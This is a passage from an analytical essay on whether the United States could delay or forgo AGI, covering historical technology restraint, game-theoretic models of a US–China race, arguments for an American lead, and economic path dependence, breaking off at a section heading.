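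Another objection is that accidents can send similar societies in very different directions if influence follows a power law, in which a few people and events account for most of the total effect. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A different officer might have reported it as real, and nuclear war might have followed. But this example mostly shows that an accident can end a civilisation, not that a surviving civilisation would go without a useful invention.

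Movable type is a better example for critics of determinism. Printers in China used it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had far less effect there than in Europe, partly because they needed type for thousands of characters. The same invention can have very different effects in two societies, so policy can still influence much of what follows from an invention even if the invention is certain.

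The economist Matt Clancy concludes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022) that policy can have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones probably show up eventually in some form. New technologies often combine older ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. An inventor can choose five components from 100 in about 75 million ways. Nobody can try every combination, and designs that get an early lead, often by luck, tend to keep it. But only a small share of the combinations may be useful, people can discover the same laws of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead.

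This view seems about right, and more plausible than the idea that technology can develop in only one way. If it is right, very capable machines are likely in the long run, but the decade, the country and the kind of machine are still open.

### The difference a delay makes

Barnett and colleagues largely concede the point about timing. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and claim only that governments cannot forgo it entirely. They also argue that delay would be a mistake, because automation will bring material abundance and longer lives. That argument would be unnecessary if nobody could cause a delay. Since they give no date, a government can accept their account of history and still try to keep AGI out of the United States until after 2035.

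Bostrom's condition is also ambiguous. If it refers to science and technology in general, the conjecture implies that people will build AGI even if every government bans it for centuries, so long as other research continues. That is a bold claim that nobody can test. If the condition refers to work on the particular technology, a lasting ban would violate it, and the conjecture has no bearing on whether such a ban can last. A catastrophe that ended all research would violate the condition on either reading.

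Smith does give dates. He says that halving the pace of progress might bring the intelligence explosion in 2037 instead of 2032, or in 2030 instead of 2028, and he considers this a small gain. The delay follows from a short formula. If the threshold is r years away at the present pace, and policy cuts the pace to a fraction s of what it would have been, the delay is

r × (1/s − 1).

A threshold in 2032 is roughly five and a half years away from late 2026. Halving the pace of progress adds another five and a half years, cutting it to a quarter adds about 16, and cutting it to a tenth adds about 50. Slowing and halting differ only in degree, and the figure of "a few extra years" assumes that the pace is halved. Even that delay would change whether the threshold is reached by 2035.

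His stronger point is his doubt that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, could keep up with an intelligence explosion even with several more years of preparation. He may be right that delay would be useless, but a useless delay could still change when AGI is built. Grace describes a related habit among people who worry about AI of treating any pressure above zero as unlimited, so that they count a temporary delay as no delay at all.

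### What people have declined to build

Most technologies that people could build but haven't are uninteresting cases, because nobody wants them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it could harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three such cases that its researchers have investigated.

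Geoengineering, which would offset global warming, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, drug companies could have tested vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner. Nobody ran such a trial until regulators had already approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

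In all three cases, social norms made it hard for anyone to go against the consensus. A company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators might not have survived the reaction. Regulators also had little reason to relax the rules, since they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Norms can weaken quickly, though. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

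These sums are large, but it is unclear who would have received them, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong restraint. Most of the benefit of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine goes to the public, and companies can't charge for it, whereas a company that builds AGI expects to sell it. Two of the cases also fit the rule that bans hold where substitutes exist, because countries had other sources of electricity and drug companies had other ways to test vaccines.

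Maas looks at many more cases in less detail. His preliminary list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said still needed investigation. They include "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and OGAS, an early computer network that a Soviet committee rejected. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed, and assume in hindsight that the projects governments dropped would never have worked.

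That bias is probably real, but a list compiled by searching for restraint is biased the other way. Governments dropped some of these projects because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubts about whether they would work. Such cases are evidence against the idea that states always pursue a strategic technology, but they are not much help to someone who hopes to stop one that works and makes money. Maas himself warns that AI lacks several things that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long period of development without profitable products, or a single institution in charge.

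Grace questions whether there is an incentive to build superintelligence. If it would probably destroy the people who made it, it is worthless to them, so they have no economic reason to build it and would do so only by mistake. But such mistakes are easy to make when people disagree about the risk, and a developer who expects a 90% chance of enormous wealth may accept a 10% chance of disaster.

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that competition pushes companies to race even if all of them privately think it is madness. Five months before his own essay appeared, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize replied to Sharpe that developers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they already have good reason to weigh the danger. In his view, they go at different speeds because they disagree about facts and forecasts. If so, strong evidence of danger could change what they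 choose to build, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the future is already fixed. Barnett could answer that no such evidence will appear, but that would be a claim about AI, which the history of aluminium can't support.

### Five attempts at restraint

The table compares five cases in which governments or scientists tried to hold a technology back, to test the rule that bans fail against quick, irreplaceable advantages. Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change, which a tool called CRISPR made fairly easy.

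| Technology | What people tried to prevent, and for how long | Means | Substitute | How soon an advantage would come | Who broke or evaded the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Cloned babies; about 30 years since Dolly the sheep | National laws, medical ethics | Fertility treatment, for most would-be parents | Decades | Nobody, as far as anyone has proved |
| Heritable gene editing | Babies from edited embryos; about 14 years since the first CRISPR tools | National laws, scientists' norms | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | Decades | He Jiankui in China, 2018 |
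| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling; since 1975 | A treaty without inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons, for major powers | Quickly in a war, though the effects are hard to control | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale; Iraq |
| Nuclear weapons | Spread to more countries; since 1970 | A treaty with inspections, alliances, sanctions | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally, for some countries | As soon as a country has a usable weapon | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, of which only North Korea got the bomb |
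| Strong encryption | Export from the United States; until 2000 | Licences for the export of weapons | Foreign software | At once | People who spread the program PGP online from 1991 |

Cloning and gene editing fit the rule well. If a country had cloned its best scientists in the late 1990s, the clones would only now be starting their careers. When He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Grace finds it notable that countries hold back without explicit coordination, even though genetic changes could make them more competitive. But AGI would be useful as soon as it worked, so neither case is much of a guide to it.

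The encryption controls also fit, although they had more effect than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They write that the government prosecuted developers and that its efforts collapsed within five years. The second claim is roughly true of the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, which officials announced in 1993 and soon had to drop. But federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, for about three years and never charged him. The export rules lasted until 2000, and until then American companies sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad. The controls eventually failed because anyone with an ordinary computer could copy the software, and programmers in other countries could write their own.

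The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 without obvious harm, but it could rely on its nuclear weapons. A country that stopped work on AGI while a rival continued in secret might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

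Nuclear weapons are the main example that Barnett and colleagues use, but they are the hardest of the five to explain with their rule. A bomb offers a quick and overwhelming military advantage, so the rule implies that any country able to build one would have done so. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned, and nine countries have the bomb today. One could reasonably defend the rule by saying that American protection was a substitute for countries such as Germany and Japan. But almost any abandoned technology has something that could later be called a substitute, so unless Barnett and colleagues say in advance what counts as one, no ban could prove them wrong.

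Efforts to limit nuclear weapons didn't prevent the first bomb, but they later limited how many countries had the weapon to nine. If the main danger comes from the first superintelligence, a treaty that limited superintelligence to nine countries would not prevent that danger. AI Impacts raises a similar concern about comparing AI with nuclear power, because the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

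### How AGI compares

An attempt to restrain AGI would have a much better chance before a model is trained than after. Before training, AGI resembles nuclear weapons, because frontier training needs very large data centres and chips that few companies can make. A government can find these much more easily than it could have found copies of the encryption program PGP. AI Impacts warns that a data centre that trains a model may be hard to tell apart from one that updates a search engine, so a government would need to do more than locate the buildings. Once a model exists, AGI resembles encryption, because someone can steal or publish the model's files, which then spread like other software.

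Commercial incentives work against restraint more strongly for AI than in most of these cases. Nobody was making much money from cloned babies or anthrax, whereas AI companies already have large revenues and expect far larger ones. Encryption was also sold commercially, and controls on it failed. The best counterexample may be chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and aerosol propellants that damage the ozone layer, which AI Impacts lists as a plausible case but has not investigated. Companies sold them profitably around the world, yet governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them and later agreed to phase them out. But chemical companies could develop and sell replacements, so this success is also consistent with the rule.

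None of these cases is a precedent for the whole world permanently giving up a technology that was already profitable, had no good substitute and promised a quick advantage. Keeping AGI out of the world forever would therefore be something new. Delaying it in one country is a much smaller goal, and even the failed controls on encryption kept weaker products on foreign markets for years.

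## Whether rivalry forces the United States to continue

The usual objection to the United States delaying AGI is that China will build it first. If the objection is right, an American government that would much rather wait might still build AGI, because it fears coming second more than it fears the technology.

### How competition narrows choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general mechanism behind this fear and called it military–economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt powerful technologies become richer and better armed, and over time they conquer the others, outcompete them or frighten them into copying. Eventually almost every surviving society uses these technologies, even if most would have preferred a world without them.

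Competition leaves plenty of choice at small scales. Amish communities in Pennsylvania can do without cars and mains electricity because the United States defends them, but the United States could not have given up engines and electricity in 1900 and remained a great power. Scale is also the main condition Dafoe puts on his claim. Competition narrows the options of whole societies over long periods, but a historian studying one laboratory over ten years will find many points where people could have chosen differently.

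The competition also has to be strong. From the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns tightly controlled gunmaking, and Japanese firearms improved very little for over two hundred years. No foreign power seriously threatened the country until American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Dafoe's mechanism explains Japan's eventual modernization well, but it came after a delay of two centuries.

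In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders speed up the adoption of technology because they don't want other countries to attack or coerce them. They find statistical evidence that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. Most of these countries were adopting foreign inventions, so the finding is weaker evidence about a country deciding whether to invent something. The finding also suggests that two dominant powers put less pressure on each other than five or six rivals would.

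The United States and China compete hard, and AGI could plausibly give either an advantage. But selection needs many competitors and enough time for some to fail. This rivalry has two, both with nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to eliminate the other before the decision about AGI has to be made. So the pressure on the United States to continue would come from its leaders' expectations of what China will do, which can be wrong or can change.

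AI companies fit Dafoe's conditions better. A company that stopped frontier training would probably lose researchers, customers and investors to its competitors within months. But one law could stop frontier training at all the American companies together, whereas no authority can stop it in both the United States and China.

### The race as a game

With two players who try to predict each other, game theory is a better tool than evolution. Suppose each country either races to superintelligence or holds back. The payoffs below are invented:

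- winning alone is worth 10
- mutual restraint is worth 5 to each
- a race that both finish is worth 5 to each
- being left behind is worth 0
- a catastrophe costs each country 100, whoever causes it

In the low-risk case, the probability of catastrophe is 2% if one country races and 3% if both do. In the high-risk case it is 10% and 12%. If the United States races alone at low risk, its expected payoff is

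0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8.

The other results come from the same calculation.

| United States | China | American payoff, low risk | American payoff, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| Holds back | Races | −2 | −10 |
| Races | Races | 1.85 | −7.6 |

When the risk is low, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing yields 7.8 rather than 5, and if China races, it yields 1.85 rather than −2. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1.85, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and most people who say that rivalry forces the United States to continue have something like it in mind.

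When the risk is high, the United States' best choice depends on what China does. If China holds back, the United States should too, because its payoff is 5 if it holds back and −1 if it races. If China races, the United States does badly by racing (−7.6) but worse by holding back (−10). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, since neither country gains by being the only one to change course. The United States does better by holding back as long as it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that China will do the same.

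The result depends on a few assumptions more than on the rest:

- **The risk from a single racer.** With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma ends once that risk exceeds about 4.5%. Above that, a country no longer wants to race against a rival that holds back.
- **The risk that a second racer adds.** If one racer means a 10% chance of catastrophe and two mean more than about 14%, a country should stay out even when its rival races.
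- **The cost of being left behind.** If it is −50 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser, restraint is still stable at high risk. But the United States would now have to be 89% sure of China before holding back.
- **The size of the prize.** If winning alone is worth 100, racing against a restrained rival pays until the risk is close to 50%.

The two countries may also disagree about the risk, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other considers terrible. If American leaders believe the high figures and Chinese leaders believe the low ones, China races whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to race too.

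*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real situation resembles the high-risk case, which it calls a "trust dilemma". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a co-author of the second paper, runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. A model of this kind can show that restraint is compatible with governments' self-interest, which counters the claim that it never could be. It can't establish whether the risk is 2% or 10%, and leaders' beliefs about the risk matter more here than the risk itself.

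### How much safety a lead can buy

Real developers also choose how much safety work to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams that differ in skill. Safety work slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

The case of two teams that know each other's skill is simple enough to work through. Suppose the leader chooses safety s and is ahead by an amount d, measured on the same scale. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, so overtaking is worth about s − d. A safe victory by the leader is worth 1 − e to the other team, where e is its enmity: 0 if it doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The other team will therefore stay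 behind if

s − d ≤ s × (1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can be this safe without losing its place, and no safer.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 20%, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would raise safety to 40%, as would doubling the lead. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

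In the full model, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when willingness to take risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that information increases the danger, because teams that know how close their competitors are have a stronger reason to cut corners. This is a drawback of public rankings of AI models, though governments also need information about each other to agree on limits.

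The model can't show that rivalry forces anyone to race, because every team in it is already racing. Nobody has the option of stopping.

### The case for an American lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead of China. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length essay on AGI, *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give whoever has it complete military dominance. Lawfare notes that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

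Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. In his view, such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines and sabotaging missiles with swarms of tiny drones. He thinks a lead of months might suffice if progress is fast enough.

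Technology was probably only part of the reason for the result of the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued a few years later that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, allowed the coalition's advanced weapons to do so much damage. The coalition had also spent years building those weapons and training people to use them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how electricity changed warfare and concludes that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but after long delays, and that they favour countries with a strong industrial base. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in models would matter much less than the ability to put them to use.

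Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence, unlike electricity, would design its own applications. This is a good reply to the claim that research would take decades, but it is less convincing about production, because somebody still has to build the factories, the interceptors and the millions of drones. To argue that a lead of only months could be decisive, he relies mainly on hacking, smaller drone swarms and new biological weapons. A single attack of that kind might work, but a government would be staking its survival on disabling all of its rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt.

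His second argument is that a lead makes development safer, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports it. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it can control its systems, while a country two months ahead probably would not dare to. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because both governments would have strong reasons to break it and would each fear that the other was about to. In terms of the game, he assumes that being left behind would be very damaging and that China is very unlikely to show restraint, and those assumptions lead to racing.

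But a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it to slow down. A government that believes every month could decide a war will find it very hard to give up six months of its lead. Aschenbrenner's plan requires American leaders to be frightened enough of China to race and then calm enough to slow down at the most critical moment. He also considers only the lead and leaves out enmity, the other quantity in the formula. Reducing enmity would allow the same increase in safety, and a race for military dominance is likely to increase enmity.

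Katzke and Futerman argue that his own assumptions undermine his case. If superintelligence would let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders care about survival, they would have strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war before the United States finished it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected a similar response in 2025, and hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter either side from trying to win outright. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

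The other dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army could never be overthrown, but an American president with one would also be hard to remove.

This is a strong objection to the belief that racing is the safe choice. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that cooperation is achievable, but that conclusion needs more support, because both restraint and racing are stable in a trust dilemma. Two governments may both race even if restraint would leave them better off. The argument also applies only to leaders who accept its premises. A president who expects AI to be extremely profitable and not especially dangerous still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

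### What the two governments are trying to win

Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins," a line that became famous and is quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative site. Roll Call has transcribed the speech. Taken alone, the line sounds like a presidential commitment to building superintelligence before China does.

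In the same speech, however, Trump announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. So he was talking about AI in general. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes his social media post from the day before, which used "AI" in the same line. He didn't say what winning would mean, and a country could win in sales, military use or scientific discoveries without building superintelligence in the strict sense.

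In the speech, Trump said that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", though he added that law enforcement could step in if necessary. He also rejected international control. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures and that neither the United States nor China had signed, although the two were discussing a channel for AI concerns. This is good evidence that current American policy is to continue. It is much weaker evidence that China forces the United States to continue, because Trump also gave economic reasons and dismissed the warnings about catastrophe. If he thinks the risk is negligible, he would have no reason to hold back even without a rival.

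China's government has mostly emphasised adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% of their potential use by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. According to Gulf News, Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, a position one would expect from the leader of the country in second place. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that can mean either AGI or AI with general uses.

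Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI now looked certain and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. The government could back such companies on a much larger scale, and Aschenbrenner expects it to once it understands the stakes. American officials would be foolish to rule this out, but much of the case for racing depends on what the Chinese government might do later.

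The Manhattan Project shows that work begun to beat a rival can continue after the rival has stopped competing, because the people doing it have acquired other reasons to finish. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had captured documents showing that the German project was nowhere near a weapon, but the work at Los Alamos went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that December, and he seems to have been the only scientist who resigned because the original reason had disappeared.

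If China is mainly pursuing adoption, the United States may be closer to racing alone than its leaders believe. In the high-risk case of the game, racing alone has a payoff of −1, compared with 5 for mutual restraint.

### How far ahead the United States is

Trump told the UN that the United States leads China "by a lot". RedState supports his claim by counting data centres, putting the total between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States and at 376 in China. The count is a poor measure, since one huge site can hold more computing power than hundreds of small ones.

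On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Those figures cover only released models, so they miss any that companies use only internally. They also predate the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic, which could widen the gap if Chinese companies haven't sped up as well.

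Part of the lead comes from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it has tightened the rules several times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But China still gets chips through smuggling and buys chips designed to fall just below the limits, and the controls give it a strong reason to develop its own. Aschenbrenner thinks China could eventually make enough chips with older methods and then build power plants for them faster than the United States can. He may well be right about electricity, since China has added roughly as much capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has.

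The government has not treated these controls as a matter of national survival. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the controls had allowed, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That could be a sensible commercial strategy, but a government that expected the loser of the race to fall under foreign domination would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win.

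China also gains directly from American progress. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Aschenbrenner argues that security at American companies is so weak that China could steal their best algorithms, or the finished AGI itself. He concludes that the companies must secure their secrets. Until they do, each American advance also helps China, so racing faster gives the United States a much smaller lead than it seems to.

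A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the lead is L months at the normal pace, the United States slows to a fraction s of that pace, and China moves at a fraction v. China catches up after

L / (v − s) months.

With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop completely for seven months, or go at half speed for 14, before China caught up, if China continued at full speed. If China relied on copying American work so much that an American slowdown also cut China's pace to 80%, the United States could go at half speed for about 23 months. Tighter export controls would lengthen these periods, and better Chinese chips would shorten them. Rivalry therefore doesn't prevent the United States from slowing down on its own for a year or so, though a ten-year delay would require China to slow down too.

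## How earlier investment constrains later choices

Even without a rival, a country might find it hard to stop building AGI because of what it has already built and learned. Its companies own specialised equipment, its engineers have trained for one kind of work, and customers have reorganised around the products. Economists have studied how such commitments accumulate since the 1980s, mostly using more ordinary examples than AI, and they still disagree about how often these commitments make it hard to change course.

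### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known model comes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, for example because engineers learn to improve it.

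Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey for economic historians, illustrates the model with simple payoffs. Each person values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × n(A) | 8 + 0.1 × n(B) |
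| Person who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × n(A) | 10 + 0.1 × n(B) |

At first everyone takes their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. People who prefer B switch to A when

8 + 0.1 × n(A) > 10 + 0.1 × n(B),

which simplifies to n(A) − n(B) > 20. From then on both groups choose A, and its lead grows with every adopter. If B gets more than 20 ahead first, B takes the whole market instead.

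The gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses takes n² tosses on average to reach n, so it takes about 440 adoptions on average for either technology to gain a lead of 21. Half of such markets would tip within about 330 adoptions. Someone who knew every payoff in the table could predict that one technology would win, but not which one, because that depends on the order in which people happened to arrive.

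The result depends on increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the article, also considers technologies that become less attractive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which uses up the best dam sites first. In that case, whichever technology gets ahead loses customers to the other, and both stay in use. Both can also stay in use if the gains from adoption level off early enough.

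Once A has locked in, a small subsidy for B achieves nothing. To win back a person who prefers B, a government has to pay slightly more than

0.1 × (A's lead) − 2,

which is 2 at a lead of 40 and 8 at a lead of 100. Even that only stops the lead from growing, because the other half of the population still chooses A. To win them over too, the government must pay 0.1 times the lead plus 2. If it pays everyone that much until the lead is back to 20, the total cost is about 100 from a lead of 40 and about 640 from a lead of 100.

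Influencing the choice at the start is much cheaper. Paying the first ten people enough to choose A costs about 16 in total and raises A's chance of taking the market from 50% to 74%. Arthur therefore recommends that a government with a clear favourite support it at the outset, but he warns that the government may not know which technology will turn out better.

The model has a serious limitation when applied to AGI. It assumes that everyone must replace worn-out equipment with one of two technologies, so it can explain which one wins but can't show that people had to adopt either.

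The model can be changed slightly to let people refuse both technologies. Suppose refusing is worth 15 to a person who prefers A. That person would refuse A at the start, when it is worth only 10, and would keep refusing until something else had produced 50 adoptions of A. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20, so refusing it means a loss of 5. After 200, the loss is 15. The loss keeps growing with further adoptions, but refusing never becomes impossible.

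### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

The most famous supposed example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the metal type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with this layout, and competitors were finding ways to avoid jams altogether. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a main row of ten letters that were enough to spell over 70% of English words.

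Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY typewriters. Offices bought those typewriters because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY too, although their machines had never needed it.

David attributes this to three features of the industry. A typist's training had to match the machine, the whole system became cheaper as more people used it, and training was hard to undo. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was still expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the investment already made in typists' skills.

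David also called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's layout became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout.

Puffert, who worked as David's research assistant on the article, concedes much of this. He agrees that the Navy's evidence was dubious and that retraining typists would probably not pay for itself. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, while an ergonomics expert Puffert consulted puts it at about 10%. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the typing schools, which are the core of David's explanation. History probably does explain why we use this layout,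 as David argues, but his critics are probably right that nobody loses much by keeping it.

In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that economists had been running together:

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A factory owner picks a power system, knowing that the plant will use it for decades.
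- Second-degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- Third-degree: people choose or keep the worse option even though they know of a better one and could reach it at a cost worth paying.

They think the first two are very common and the third is rare. They argue mainly that someone can usually make money by moving people to the better option. In Arthur's second example, A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. Every newcomer picks A, although 100 people would get about 1,900 in total from B and only 1,500 from A. A company that owned B could pay the first 20 people a total of about 63 to choose it, then charge the next 80 a total of up to about 950.

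An early lead can also disappear, as it did with video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with longer tapes, which could hold a whole film or football game, and outsold Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Increasing returns hadn't protected Betamax's early lead, and they probably helped VHS to drive it out of the market later, since shops stocked more films for the more popular system.

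The argument about profit works well for products that somebody owns, but less well for options such as driving less or, for a country, going without AGI. Nobody holds a patent on these options, so nobody can pay people to choose them and recover the money later. The evidence also comes mostly from private markets. Decisions about AI policy are made outside those markets, where Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about lock-in.

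Britain's coal wagons, which remained small and badly maintained until the mid-twentieth century, may be the best candidate for third-degree lock-in. According to research that Puffert cites, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But coal mines and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law required railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced most of the wagons. The government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and the problem was soon solved. The lock-in was severe and expensive, but much of it came from ownership rules that Parliament could change.

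### Civilian reactors that began in submarines

Governments sometimes create the early lead. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the US Navy did this for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The Navy adopted the design early and developed it heavily to power submarines. In the 1950s American officials badly wanted to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the quickest way was to adapt a reactor they already had.

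The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up less than four years after construction began, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* says it was a modified 60-megawatt naval reactor and that the Atomic Energy Commission paid most of the cost. By the time other designs were ready for the market, engineers had years of experience with light-water reactors. Each new order added to that experience and made the next one more sensible. Arthur recommends this kind of early push, but the Navy was choosing a design for submarines, not power stations.

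Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with equal development. That is plausible but hard to test. Liebowitz and Margolis object to such claims in general, because nobody can know what engineers would have learned from research they never did.

Light water's dominance determined which type of reactor Americans built but had much less influence on how many. During the 1970s and 1980s, American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. A country can be locked in to a technology and still build much less of it. Similarly, accumulated experience could explain why most AI companies rely on large language models, but it would not show that they must keep training bigger ones.

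### Three kinds of lock-in to fossil fuels

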